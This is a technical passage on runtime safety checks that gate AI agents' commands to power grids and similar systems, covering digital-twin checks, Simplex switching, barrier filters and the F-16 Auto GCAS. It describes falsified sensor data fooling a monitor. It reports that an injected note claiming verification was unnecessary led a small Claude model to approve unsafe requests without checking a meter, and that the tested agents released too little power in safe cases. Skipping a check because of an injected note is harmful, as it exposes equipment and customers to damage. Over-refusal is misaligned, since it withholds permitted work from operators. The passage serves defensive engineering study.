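The vector θ contains the angles at all buses, f the flows on all lines, and p the net power that each bus feeds into the grid (generation minus load). D is a diagonal matrix with the value 1/x for each line. A has one row per line, with 1 in the column of the bus where the line starts, −1 in the column of the bus where it ends, and 0 elsewhere, and Aᵀ is its transpose. The equation for p expresses a physical law, the conservation of energy at every bus. The check takes p as input, solves for θ, and then calculates f. One generator, called the slack, makes up any difference between total generation and total load.

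Suppose three lines with equal reactance connect buses 1, 2 and 3 in a triangle, and each line is rated at 110 megawatts. A generator at bus 1 sends 150 megawatts to a load at bus 3, and nothing is connected at bus 2. The power splits between the direct line and the path through bus 2. That path has twice the reactance, so it carries 50 megawatts and the direct line carries 100. If 1/x is 1,000 megawatts per radian for each line, the angles are 0.1 radians at bus 1, 0.05 at bus 2 and 0 at bus 3.

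Now an agent proposes to open the line from 1 to 2. The check deletes that line from the model and solves it again. In the new solution, all 150 megawatts flow over the direct line, which is 136% of its rating, so the check rejects the action and reports the overloaded line.

If the agent instead proposes to raise the transfer to 160 megawatts, the direct line carries two thirds of that, or 106.7 megawatts. This is below the model's 110-megawatt rating, so the check releases the command. But if the line's true rating is 5% lower, or 104.5 megawatts, the command overloads the line, and the check cannot detect this because it uses the model's rating.

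The copy of the grid's state also has to be up to date. If two agents each ask for 10 megawatts more while the transfer is 150 megawatts, each request passes alone, but together they put 113.3 megawatts on the direct line, which is too much. The check therefore has to handle commands one at a time and update its copy after releasing each one.

### What TwinGridShield guarantees

Rafy states the release rule formally. Let x be the estimated state, a the proposed action, f̂(x, a) the state that the twin predicts, and S the set of states that break none of the encoded limits. The check releases the action only if the command is well formed and f̂(x, a) lies in S. Rafy calls S the safe set, but "constraint set" is more accurate because S concerns only one moment.

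Rafy then proves that no released command leads to a state outside S, under three assumptions:

- Every request to the equipment passes through the check.
- The equipment carries out only released commands.
- The twin exactly predicts every quantity that the limits refer to.

The proof is short. The rule releases a command only if the predicted state is in S. The first two assumptions rule out any other route to the equipment, and under the third, the real state equals the predicted one. Engineers can satisfy the first two with access controls, but the third is never exactly true of a real grid.

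Rafy tested the design on a standard model grid with 14 buses, five generators and 20 lines. The model comes without line ratings tight enough for such a test, so Rafy set each rating to 1.35 times the line's normal flow or to 25 megawatts, whichever was larger. A random source, not a language model, proposed the actions. Rafy set it to pick an unsafe action with a probability of 0.84 in 500 "attacked" trials and 0.06 in 500 ordinary ones. In the attacked trials it proposed 421 unsafe actions, or 84.2%. That rate reflects the 0.84 setting and is not evidence of how often an attacker could mislead a real agent.

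Without any defence, all 421 unsafe commands would have reached the grid. A check of the command format also let all 421 through. A text filter let 210 through because it matched the wording of only two of the four attack styles. TwinGridShield let none through and blocked no safe action.

That result was almost guaranteed, because Rafy used the same DC model, grid state, ratings and limits both to label actions as unsafe and to decide which ones to release. The two calculations could disagree only if the program had a bug. Rafy acknowledges this and presents the result as a test of the software, which is a useful purpose. The trials also show that the check is fast, taking less than half a millisecond in 95% of cases. Over all 1,000 trials, the check refused 461 commands, of which 330 would have overloaded a line, 66 would have split the grid, and 65 would have cut off too much load.

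In a second, more informative experiment, Rafy left the check's model unchanged but altered the simulated grid so that the third assumption no longer held. In one version, the true load at each bus differed from the reported load by a random amount up to a set percentage. In the other, every true line rating was lower than the modelled one. The table gives the unsafe acceptance, the share of truly unsafe actions that the check released.

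| Size of the error | Loads wrong by up to this much | True ratings lower by this much |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Load errors do less harm than rating errors because some are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel in the flow on a line. The rating errors all make the check more likely to approve an unsafe action. The percentages depend on which actions the random source proposed, so they do not predict the error rate for a real agent on a real grid.

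The check produced no false blocks (refusals of safe actions) at any error level. The rating errors could not cause any, because the true ratings were lower than the modelled ones, so a flow within the true rating was also within the modelled one. If the true ratings were higher than the modelled ones, the check would refuse safe actions.

Both kinds of rating error occur in practice. A line can safely carry less current on a hot day because it sheds less heat, yet many operators have used one rating for a whole season or for all conditions. *Docket No. RM20-16*, from the US energy regulator FERC, notes that such ratings understate what the grid can carry during many hours of the year and may overstate it at other times. Its draft rule calls for ratings that change with the air temperature.

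### What DC power flow leaves out

The full equations for an alternating-current grid, which engineers call AC power flow, contain two balances at each bus i:

Pᵢ = vᵢ Σⱼ vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ),

Qᵢ = vᵢ Σⱼ vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ).

P is active power, which does useful work. Q is reactive power, which oscillates between the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment and strongly affects voltage. The v's are voltage magnitudes, θᵢⱼ is the angle difference θᵢ − θⱼ, and G and B describe the lines' electrical properties, with G reflecting their resistance. No formula solves these equations directly, so a program starts from a guess, calculates how much the two sides differ, corrects the guess with a linear approximation, and repeats until the difference is negligible.

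DC power flow approximates the full AC equations with a linear system that can be solved in one step. *Voltage-Sensitive Distribution Factors for Contingency Analysis and Topology Optimization* (Titz, Witthaut and colleagues, 2025) lists its three assumptions: the lines lose no energy, voltage angle differences across lines are small, and every voltage is close to its set point. The model omits reactive power entirely.

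A check based on DC power flow cannot test a voltage limit because it does not calculate voltage magnitudes. Titz and colleagues simulated splitting a substation in a small test grid, and the voltage on one of the two resulting nodes fell from 225 to 198 kilovolts, a drop of 12%. A DC check could approve that action without detecting the drop. Titz and colleagues warn that DC results become unreliable when voltage limits constrain the grid.

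The line flows from a DC check are also approximate. A line heats up according to its current, which is proportional to √(P² + Q²)/v. In the three-bus example, suppose the direct line carries 30 megavars (the unit of reactive power) as well as its 106.7 megawatts, and the voltage is 3% below nominal. The current then equals that of a line carrying 114 megawatts of active power at nominal voltage, which exceeds the rating of 110 even though the DC check approved the command. Westerbeck, van Dijk and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated DC loadflow solver for topology optimization*, put the error of DC flows at up to 10% compared with AC. Underestimating a flow by 10% is about as bad as overestimating a rating by 10%, which led to an unsafe acceptance rate of 16.85% in Rafy's experiment.

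Grid operators often choose generator outputs by DC optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest outputs that satisfy the DC equations and the limits. Baker (2019), in *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible*, proved that no such solution satisfies the AC equations. In the DC model, total generation equals total load. In an AC grid, the generators must also cover losses, so total generation is always greater than the load and no set of outputs can meet both conditions.

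The proof assumes that loads draw a fixed amount of active and reactive power, that power flows on at least one line (so some of it is lost), that the matrix of line properties is symmetric, and that all line resistances and reactances are positive. These assumptions hold in most studies of this kind.

The theorem is about a physical law, so it does not mean that every DC-optimal plan would damage equipment. If an operator sent such a plan to a real grid, the slack generator would produce a little more to cover the losses, and the power would flow as the AC equations require. Baker argues that the predicted voltages and angles would still be wrong, because the DC model fixes every voltage at its nominal value. A check has to solve the AC equations to determine whether the real voltages and currents stay within their limits.

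Two other studies indicate how much the difference matters. *A Linear Outer Approximation of Line Losses for DC-based Optimal Power Flow* (2021) ran an AC power flow on solutions from several simplified models. Plain DC solutions led to the largest violations, especially of line ratings and generator capacity. Johnson and Shin (2026), in *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow*, estimated the smallest correction that would make DC-optimal plans satisfy the AC equations and network limits on a range of benchmark grids. On average, generators with 15.6% of total capacity had to change their output, and the corrected plan cost 1.10% more than one that used the AC equations from the start. An agent that plans with a DC solver will therefore regularly propose settings that need correction, and a check that uses the same DC model will not detect the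 problem.

Computing time is no longer a good reason to avoid AC equations for a single action. Johnson and Shin cite an AC optimization of a grid with 78,484 buses that took about 16 seconds on a graphics processor. Checking an action is easier than optimizing the grid, because the agent has already chosen the action and the check only has to solve the equations for it.

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, measured how accurate an AC check can be. The test used a model distribution feeder with 123 buses and 26 solar installations, and requests to let some of the installations export more power, which raises the voltage. Xia simulated the "true" grid separately from the operator's twin, so the check was not graded against its own model, unlike in Rafy's first experiment. All of the requests would have brought the highest voltage close to the limit of 1.05 per unit. With unfalsified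 data, the check and its bad-data tests approved 3% of the unsafe requests and refused 3% of the safe ones. None of the wrongly approved requests would have pushed the voltage more than 0.5% over the limit.

### Losing any one element

TwinGridShield tests the grid with all its remaining lines in service, so it does not enforce the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after losing any single element. The three-bus grid breaks this rule before the agent acts. At 150 megawatts, losing any one of the three lines forces the whole transfer onto a route rated at 110 megawatts. The largest transfer that meets the rule is therefore 110 megawatts, but the check approved 160.

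In this example, a strict N-1 check would reject a command to lower the transfer from 150 to 130 megawatts because the grid would still violate the rule afterwards, even though the command makes the grid safer. The check therefore needs an exception for actions that reduce an existing violation.

To test for N-1, the program removes each element in turn from the predicted state and calculates the flows again. The DC equations allow a shortcut. Westerbeck and colleagues use the standard formula

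f′ℓ = fℓ + Lℓₖ fₖ,

where fℓ and fₖ are the flows on lines ℓ and k before the outage, f′ℓ is the flow on line ℓ after the loss of line k, and Lℓₖ is the line outage distribution factor, the share of the lost flow that moves to line ℓ. To find it, imagine that 1 megawatt enters the grid at one end of line k and leaves at the other, while line k is still in service. If tℓ and tₖ are the resulting flows on the two lines, then

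Lℓₖ = tℓ / (1 − tₖ).

In the triangle, a megawatt sent from bus 1 to bus 2 splits into 2/3 on the line between them and 1/3 on the route through bus 3. If the line from 1 to 2 fails, the factor for the direct line from 1 to 3 is (1/3)/(1 − 2/3) = 1. The direct line therefore takes over all 50 megawatts that the failed line had carried, which brings its flow to 150 megawatts, as before.

Westerbeck and colleagues used formulas of this kind to calculate 48 million DC power flows per second on one graphics processor. Their model had 14,454 nodes and came from the daily operations of Elia Group, a grid operator in Belgium and Germany.

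AC equations take much longer, because the program has to solve them again for every outage. *Low-rank corrections to a shared reference Jacobian for GPU-parallel AC N-1 contingency* (Hunkemöller, Westerbeck and colleagues, 2026) compares solvers on a test grid with 2,869 buses and 3,804 possible outages. A fast conventional solver needed 2.35 milliseconds per outage on one processor core, or about 9 seconds for the full test, and 0.126 milliseconds on 80 cores, or about half a second. These times exclude loading the data. *Sparse Generalized-Admittance AC Power Flow for Fast Contingency Analysis and Remedial-Action Assessment* (2026) reports 6.76 milliseconds per outage on a grid with 9,241 buses. Westerbeck and colleagues count 14,384 outages on a grid of that size, so a full test would take a little over a minute and a half.

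US control rooms have to assess the grid in this way every 30 minutes, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (2024). That assessment covers the grid's current state, but an agent's command changes the grid, so the check must repeat the calculation for the predicted state. The half-second calculation is fast enough for an agent that acts every five minutes, but comparing a thousand possible actions would take eight minutes on the same 80 cores.

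The calculation also fails for some outages. One of the two methods that Hunkemöller and colleagues developed for graphics processors was almost as fast as the 80 cores but found a solution for only about 90% of outages. The other found one for about 99% but took nearly three times as long as the 80 cores. A failed calculation may mean that the grid would collapse after that outage or only that the method ran into numerical trouble. A cautious check has to treat every failure as a possible collapse, so with the faster method it would refuse nearly every action unless a second solver handled the remaining outages.

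Tests for two simultaneous losses take far more computing time. The 3,804 elements form about 7.2 million pairs, and testing them all would take 80 cores about 15 minutes. *High-performance computing enabled contingency analysis for modern power networks* (2025) reports a study of 57,122 single and double outages that took about five hours on a computing cluster, partly because it also optimized the generators and tested the stability of each case. About 10% of the cases were insecure.

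Screening all outages with a fast, approximate model can save time, because the AC equations then have to be solved only for those that look dangerous. Screening with DC power flow can miss outages that cause low voltage without overloading a line. Titz and colleagues developed a linear model that includes voltage and reactive power. It calculated 1.5 million power flows a second on the 2,869-bus grid. In their substation example, it predicted 201 kilovolts, close to the true 198. Its errors are largest when voltages leave their permitted range, but it usually still predicts the violation. This is accurate enough for screening if an AC calculation follows.

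### Margins and their cost

A check on line flows can use a margin m for prediction errors, as GridAnchor does for voltages, and enforce F − m instead of the full rating F. In the three-bus example, a 5% margin lowers the limit on the direct line from 110 to 104.5 megawatts, and the check rejects the risky transfer of 160 megawatts. But it also rejects every other transfer between 157 and 165 megawatts, all of which are safe if the rating of 110 is correct.

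The size of this trade-off depends on how accurate the predictions are and how close to its limits the grid runs. Suppose the predicted flow on the direct line has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 megawatts. Without a margin, an action that leads to a true flow of 112 megawatts has about a 25% chance of passing the check. A margin of 5 megawatts reduces this to 1%, but it raises the chance of falsely blocking an action that leads to 108 megawatts from 25% to 84%. For an action that leads to 95 megawatts, the chance of a false block stays below 0.1%. A margin therefore blocks many more safe actions on a heavily loaded grid, where operators have the most use for an agent, than on a lightly loaded one.

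In Rafy's experiment with ratings 20% too high, a 20% margin would have made the check exact again and eliminated unsafe acceptances. On the three-bus grid, that margin would lower the largest permitted transfer from 165 to 132 megawatts. Rafy recommends margins but did not measure how many safe actions they would block.

Xia measured how often a safety margin on voltage blocks safe requests. A margin of 0.5%, which lowers the limit from 1.05 to 1.045 per unit, blocked 51% of them. A margin of 1%, which lowers the limit to 1.04, blocked all of them. These figures are largely due to the test design, because Xia chose safe requests that would bring the highest voltage to between 1.04 and 1.0495 per unit. All of them were therefore above 1.04, and about half were above 1.045. The share of false blocks would be much lower in ordinary operation, where many requests are far from the limit.

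Better measurements reduce both unsafe acceptance and false blocks. One variant of Xia's check used extra voltage meters and was tested with falsified solar data. Reducing the meters' fixed error from 0.5% to 0.1% lowered unsafe acceptance from 4.0% to 1.4% and false blocks from 36% to 9%. Line ratings that adjust to the weather should have a similar effect on checks of line limits.

### When the twin has the wrong picture

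Margins work best against small random errors. Xia also simulated an attacker who falsified the readings from the solar installations, which reach the operator through the manufacturers' cloud services. The feeder has few other meters nearby, so the state estimate depends heavily on these readings, and the attacker could shift it while the residuals hardly changed. The AC check then approved 95% of the unsafe requests, even with its bad-data tests switched on. A margin of 0.5% still let 71% through, because an attacker who knows the margin can shift the estimate just far enough to satisfy it.

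The remedy that Xia proposes is to bypass the estimate for the final test. The check reads up to four smart meters that the attacker does not control, at the points where the twin predicts the largest rise in voltage. It approves the request only if, at each of them,

y + Δv̂ ≤ 1.05,

where y is the meter reading and Δv̂ is the predicted rise. The full version also carries out a quarter or half of the request first, to see if the voltage responds as predicted. This brought the unsafe acceptance down from 95% to 3%, while false blocks rose from 3% to 22%.

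The four extra readings were much less effective when Xia fed them into the state estimator instead of comparing them directly, because the false data from the solar installations outweighed them. With both methods tuned to the same rate of false blocks, the estimator let through 32% of the unsafe requests and the direct comparison let through 8%. Attacks designed against each method raised these figures to 78% and 20%.

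Ordinary mistakes in the grid's records are harder to deal with. A distribution feeder has three conductors, or phases, and the records may assign a solar installation to the wrong one. The twin then predicts the voltage rise on the wrong phase, and the check reads the wrong meters. With this error, the AC check approved 42% of the unsafe requests, and the full check, which adds meter readings and a trial step, still approved 12%.

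Xia also used real language models as the agent, which Rafy had not done. Three Claude models received the requests, along with tools for running the twin and reading meters. Under the two kinds of falsified data that Xia tried, they approved none of the unsafe requests in full and caused no violations, because they usually read the independent meters without being told to and found the discrepancy. But nothing required them to read the meters. When a note in the data claimed that verification was unnecessary, the smallest model approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and the middle one approved one after reading the wrong meters. The agents were also too cautious in safe cases, releasing only 68% to 76% of the requested power, while a simple script combined with Xia's check released 96%.

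In a final experiment, two of the models could call the check themselves, and they did so in at least 93% of cases. Making the check compulsory did not reduce the number of violations. Almost all of the remaining violations were requests the check had approved, and most of those involved a wrong phase label.

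## Keeping a system inside its limits over time

Suppose a tank overflows at 10 metres. Its inlet valve is fully open, nothing flows out, and the level is rising by 0.2 metres a minute. The valve closes evenly over 4 minutes, during which the level rises at half that rate on average and gains another 0.4 metres. The valve must therefore start closing by the time the level reaches 9.6 metres.

A check that predicts only one minute ahead acts too late. When the water is at 9.7 metres, the check predicts 9.9, which is within the limit, and lets the agent leave the valve open. A minute later the water is at 9.9 metres, and the check predicts 10.1 and orders the valve to close, but the water will still rise another 0.4 metres, past the limit. TwinGridShield has the same weakness because it compares a single predicted state with the limits. The weakness matters more for water levels, temperatures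 and stored energy than for power flows, which settle soon after a switch opens.

### The constraint set and the safe set

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, write each limit as a function φᵢ of the state x that is zero or positive as long as the limit holds. For the tank, this function is 10 − L, where L is the level in metres. The constraint set contains all states in which no limit is violated at this moment:

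C_A = { x : φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i }.

A safe set C_S is an invariant set inside the constraint set, so the system never leaves it:

x(t₀) ∈ C_S ⇒ x(t) ∈ C_S for all t ≥ t₀.

With the valve fully open, a tank at 9.7 metres is in the constraint set but not in any safe set.

Whether a set is safe depends on the controller and on what the actuators can do. The largest safe set that any available control can achieve is called the viability kernel. To find it for the tank, the state has to include the valve's opening v, which runs from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open). A valve at opening v needs 4v minutes to close, and the level rises by 0.4v² in that time. The largest safe set is therefore

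L + 0.4v² ≤ 10.

With the valve half open, the agent can wait until 9.9 metres. If the valve took 8 minutes to close from fully open, the agent would have to act at 9.2 metres, even though the tank would still overflow at 10.

### Frequency after the loss of a power station

Frequency on a power grid poses the same problem on a much shorter timescale. When a power station fails and the remaining machines slow down, the frequency initially falls at a rate of

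f₀ · ΔP / (2 · H · S),

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost power and S is the size of the system, measured as the total rating of its machines. H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the machines' kinetic energy could supply their full rated power. If a 50-hertz grid with an S of 25 gigawatts and an H of 4 seconds loses 1 gigawatt, the frequency falls by 0.25 hertz a second.

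Suppose relays start to disconnect customers at 49 hertz. With no response, the frequency reaches that level in 4 seconds. If reserve power ramps up evenly over T seconds until it replaces the whole gigawatt, the frequency falls by 0.25 · T/2 hertz, by the same arithmetic as for the valve. The reserve therefore has to be fully active within 8 seconds.

An agent that acts every five minutes can't help in those 8 seconds, and neither can a check that runs only when the agent acts, so fast automatic controllers have to respond. *New Safety Feedback Control Design to Guarantee Adequate Frequency Performance in Microgrids* (2025) describes a controller that adjusts a wind turbine's output to keep a diesel generator's speed within its permitted range after a disturbance. The paper tests it in a simulated microgrid, a small grid that can run separately from the main one.

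The slower check has to secure reserves in advance. It can do this by turning the frequency limit into a rule for the present state: at least 1 gigawatt of reserve must be available within 8 seconds. It has to recalculate that time limit after every command that changes which machines are running. If the agent replaced half of the spinning machines with solar panels, which store no kinetic energy, the frequency would fall twice as fast and the reserve would have only 4 seconds, even though every line and voltage might still be well within its limits.

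### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture pairs the agent with a backup controller, a simple, trusted controller that can keep the system safe but usually does the job less well. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, trace the idea to work from 1994 on how to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. At each step, a monitor predicts the state F(x, u_agent) that the agent's action would produce and applies this rule:

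- If F(x, u_agent) is in C_S, carry out the agent's action.
- Otherwise, carry out the backup controller's action.

Here C_S must be a safe set for this particular backup controller. A system that starts in C_S stays there, because every approved action leads to another state in C_S and the backup controller also keeps the system inside it. This holds for any agent, so engineers can retrain or replace the agent without verifying the check again, as Hobbs and colleagues point out.

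In the tank example, suppose the monitor runs once a minute and the valve is fully open. When the water is at 9.3 metres, the monitor predicts 9.5, which is in the safe set, so the agent keeps control. When the water is at 9.5 metres, the monitor predicts 9.7, which is outside the safe set, so the backup controller starts closing the valve. The water stops at 9.9 metres.

The designer also has to decide when the agent gets control back. If the agent regains it as soon as its actions are safe again, control can flip back and forth between the agent and the backup controller, which wears out valves and switches. A latched design avoids this by leaving the backup controller in charge until a separate condition is met, such as the end of a fixed waiting period or an operator's approval.

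A good backup controller can be hard to find. A car can stop and an aircraft can fly in circles, but a power grid cannot stop and still supply its customers. Even for the tank, closing the inlet prevents an overflow but leaves customers without water a few hours later. If the tank also has a minimum level, the backup controller has to respect that limit too.

### Barrier functions

A safety filter corrects the agent's action instead of replacing it. One common design uses a barrier function, a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the tank,

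h = 10 − L − 0.4v².

The filter looks for the action u that is closest to the agent's proposal and keeps h from becoming negative. For a system that changes according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, it solves

minimize ‖u − u_agent‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The first term of the condition is the rate at which h changes. α(h) is zero when h is zero and increases with h. Far from the boundary, α(h) is large, so h may fall quickly. As h gets smaller, the limit on how fast it may fall gets tighter, and at zero it may not fall at all. The condition is linear in u and the objective is quadratic, so a computer can solve the problem quickly.

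In the tank, the action u is the speed at which the agent moves the valve, between −0.25 and 0.25 of its full range per minute. The rate of change of h is −0.2v − 0.8vu. If α(h) is 0.5h per minute and the valve is fully open, the condition becomes

u ≤ 0.625h − 0.25.

Below 9.2 metres, the agent may leave the valve fully open. Above that level, the filter starts closing the valve. If the valve were still fully open at 9.4 metres, the filter would have to close it at half speed, and if it were still fully open at 9.6 metres, at full speed. Setting α(h) to 2h would delay the first correction until 9.5 metres, but the filter would have to close the valve more abruptly.

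Not every function that describes a limit works as a barrier function. The obvious choice for the tank, h = 10 − L, fails because its rate of change depends on the valve's position and not on how fast the agent is moving it (u), so the condition doesn't restrict u. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2022) handles such cases with a chain of conditions that also restricts how fast the rate can change.

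The function also has to account for the actuators' limits. Suppose an engineer uses h = 10 − L − 0.2v², which would be right for a valve that closes in 2 minutes. At the boundary, with the valve fully open, the filter would require a closing speed of 0.5 per minute, twice the real valve's maximum. The optimization would then have no solution when one is needed to keep the tank within its limit.

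The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory, runs untrusted code that outside users upload to control a group of small robots. Hobbs and colleagues explain that checking every program beforehand would be too much work, so the laboratory applies a barrier filter to the robots' movements to prevent collisions. The researchers also compared filters with Simplex switching on a simulated vehicle heading for an obstacle. Both allowed a similar range of positions and speeds, but the filters started braking slightly earlier and braked more gradually.

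This gradual correction is useful for equipment that wears out when a controller moves it abruptly, but filters can still have drawbacks. For instance, the filter that Bahi and Masrur compared with GridAnchor wasted far more renewable energy than GridAnchor did, because it enforced tightened voltage limits at every step.

### Computing the safe set in advance or simulating a recovery

Both Simplex and barrier filters need a way to tell whether a state is safe. Engineers can calculate the set of safe states in advance, as with the tank formula, so the check has very little to compute during operation. But this calculation becomes intractable for large, complex systems, and the methods that remain practical often find only a small part of the true safe set. A check that uses too small a set blocks many harmless actions.

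The alternative is to simulate the backup controller during operation. Let s(t; x) be the state after the backup controller has run for a time t from state x. The check accepts x if

s(t; x) ∈ C_A for 0 ≤ t ≤ T, and s(T; x) ∈ C_b.

The backup set, C_b, is a small set of states already known to be safe forever. For the tank, it contains all states with the valve shut and the water below 10 metres. A 4-minute simulation is enough to show that the whole recovery is safe, because the tank stays safe once it reaches this set.

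Simulation is easier to update than a precomputed safe set when the system changes. If someone installs a slower valve, the simulation needs only a new closing time, whereas the safe set has to be calculated again. This is a big advantage on a power grid, where operators open and close lines all the time. But longer predictions are less accurate, and a simulation tests only certain points in time, so it could miss a brief violation between them. A larger backup set helps because the simulation can then be shorter.

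A predictive safety filter searches for a sequence of actions that begins as close as possible to the agent's proposal, respects every limit and ends in the backup set. It carries out the first action and then searches again. The search can find recoveries that a simple, fixed backup controller would miss, so the filter lets the agent do more.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a closely related check for a spacecraft that has to stay at least 0.5 kilometres from another one. An optimizer searches for a path that keeps this distance and ends in an orbit that stays clear without any thrust. The spacecraft is in the safe set whenever such a path exists. The check switches to the path only if the main controller's next action would leave the spacecraft with no such path.

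### Keeping the last safe plan

An optimizer may fail to find an answer in time, and a neural network may propose a bad recovery. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a check that tolerates both failures, so nobody has to verify the backup controller in advance. The check always stores one complete plan that it has already found to be safe, and updates it as follows.

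1. The agent proposes a command.
2. The backup controller builds a plan that starts with this command and then brings the system to safety.
3. The check simulates the plan. If the plan respects every limit for good, it replaces the stored one. If it doesn't, or if the simulation takes too long, the check keeps the old plan.
4. The check carries out the first command of the stored plan and deletes it from the plan. When only one command is left, the check repeats it indefinitely.

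The proof of safety is again by induction. The system starts with a safe plan, only another safe plan can replace it, and the rest of a safe plan is still safe after its first command. Both controllers can be wrong, or crash, without causing a violation. The proof depends on the check having an accurate model of the plant and on the system having a safe plan at the start.

The team tested the design in simulation with groups of F-16s that started on a circle and flew straight towards its centre. The backup controller used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. That system was designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft, so it was unreliable in larger groups. The required separation was 1,500 feet. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, while the check kept them at least 1,602 feet apart.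 With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while the check kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

The check can also make a cautious backup controller less intrusive. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept them safe but forced wide detours, and no two came closer than 5,342 feet. With the check, the aircraft flew much closer to their direct routes and came within 1,600 feet of each other.

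The half-foot margin in the test with 15 aircraft is acceptable only because the check's model and the simulated aircraft were identical. Computing time could also be a problem. The team's laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and the controllers chose new commands every two seconds. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could simulate only about 7 seconds of flight for each before the next commands were due. Without faster software or several processors, a real system would often have to fall back on its stored plan.

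### A neural controller in a simulated microgrid

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) combines a barrier function with Simplex switching. The agent was a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, that controlled the voltage of a solar installation. The backup was a droop controller, a simple and widely used controller that adjusts voltage in proportion to changes in power. The equipment limits were 3% above and below 480 volts. The team tested the system on RTDS, an industry-standard real-time power system simulator.

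The controllers acted every 3.2 milliseconds, which left no time for long simulations. The team therefore calculated a barrier function h for the backup controller in advance, as a polynomial with 41 to 92 terms depending on the microgrid's configuration. During operation, the monitor used a Taylor series to estimate the value of h one control period η later:

ĥ(x, u) = h(x) + Σᵢ h⁽ⁱ⁾(x, u) · ηⁱ / i!,

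where h⁽ⁱ⁾ is the i-th time derivative of h if the agent's action u goes ahead. The series stops after a few terms (four in the main test), so the team also calculated λ(u), the largest error that this could cause. The monitor switched to the backup controller if

ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0.

It also switched if the state could, during the next period, leave the range for which λ was valid. ĥ describes only the end of the period, so the condition could miss a dip before then. This is unlikely to matter much with a period of 3.2 milliseconds.

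To test whether the monitor switched too early, the team replaced the neural network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. The upper limit was 494.4 volts, and over 100 runs the monitor switched at 492.1 volts on average, about three control periods (9 milliseconds) before the voltage would have exceeded the limit. The check therefore gave up very little of the permitted range.

The neural network was worth protecting because it brought the voltage close to its target about 30% faster than the backup controller. The table shows the average time this took in each configuration and the number of starting states, out of 100,000, from which the team could make the neural network cause a violation by slightly altering its inputs.

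| Microgrid | Neural network | Backup controller | States with a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, connected to the main grid | 67.5 ms | 102.3 ms | 8 |
| Solar and diesel, separate from the main grid | 76.8 ms | 108.8 ms | 6 |
| Solar, diesel and battery, separate from the main grid | 81.1 ms | 115.7 ms | 5 |

The monitor never intervened in the ordinary runs used for this comparison. In all 19 attacks, the neural network broke the voltage limit without the monitor and stayed within it with the monitor. This is a fairly small test, but it shows that an attacker can find rare failures that ordinary runs did not reveal.

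After each attack, the monitor returned control to the neural network once h was large enough to stay positive for another m periods at its current rate of change. In the first configuration, the backup controller had control for an average of 7 periods when m was 2 and 16 periods (about a twentieth of a second) when m was 4.

### The F-16 ground-collision system

The US Air Force has used a check of this kind on piloted aircraft since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of an F-16 that is about to fly into the ground. The pilot takes the place of the AI agent, and the backup controller has only one manoeuvre, which is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g.

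An engineer told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the system constantly calculates the path this recovery would take and compares it with the terrain ahead. It gets the terrain from a digital map and the aircraft's position from GPS and inertial sensors. If the recovery path, with a safety buffer, would touch the ground, the system starts the recovery. It hands control back once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

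In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS then pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The requirements for Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. For example, the system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when one of its supporting systems has failed. Pilots can switch it off, and one pilot said during its development that a single false alarm would probably make them do so.

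The designers therefore had to measure what counts as interference. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from this that a recovery would not bother pilots if it started with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real use, the failure rate is probably below 0.2%. By 2016 the system was on more than 600 F-16s. Defence Blog later reported that the system had saved 10 pilots and 9 aircraft, according to its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. The system also entered service on the F-35 in 2019, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. A photograph in Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic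 ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician working on the system's F-16 components in March of that year.

Auto GCAS is good evidence that a simulated recovery can work as a check on real equipment, but a check on a power grid would be harder. The ground doesn't move, the recovery manoeuvre is nearly always available, and a sudden climb rarely causes trouble for anyone else, whereas disconnecting a power station to protect one line can overload others.

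### Model error and delay

A safe set is only as accurate as the model used to compute it. If the tank's valve has become stiff and takes 5 minutes to close instead of 4, the water rises by 0.5 metres while it closes. A check that waits until the water reaches 9.6 metres before closing the valve would therefore let the tank overflow.

The usual remedy is to plan for the worst case within known bounds. If the level can rise by up to 0.22 metres a minute and the valve can need up to 4.5 minutes, the water could rise by almost 0.5 metres, so the check has to act at 9.5 metres. A barrier filter can do the same by requiring its condition to hold for every disturbance within the bounds. When the disturbances enter the equations linearly and the bounds form a box, the filter only has to test the corners of the box.

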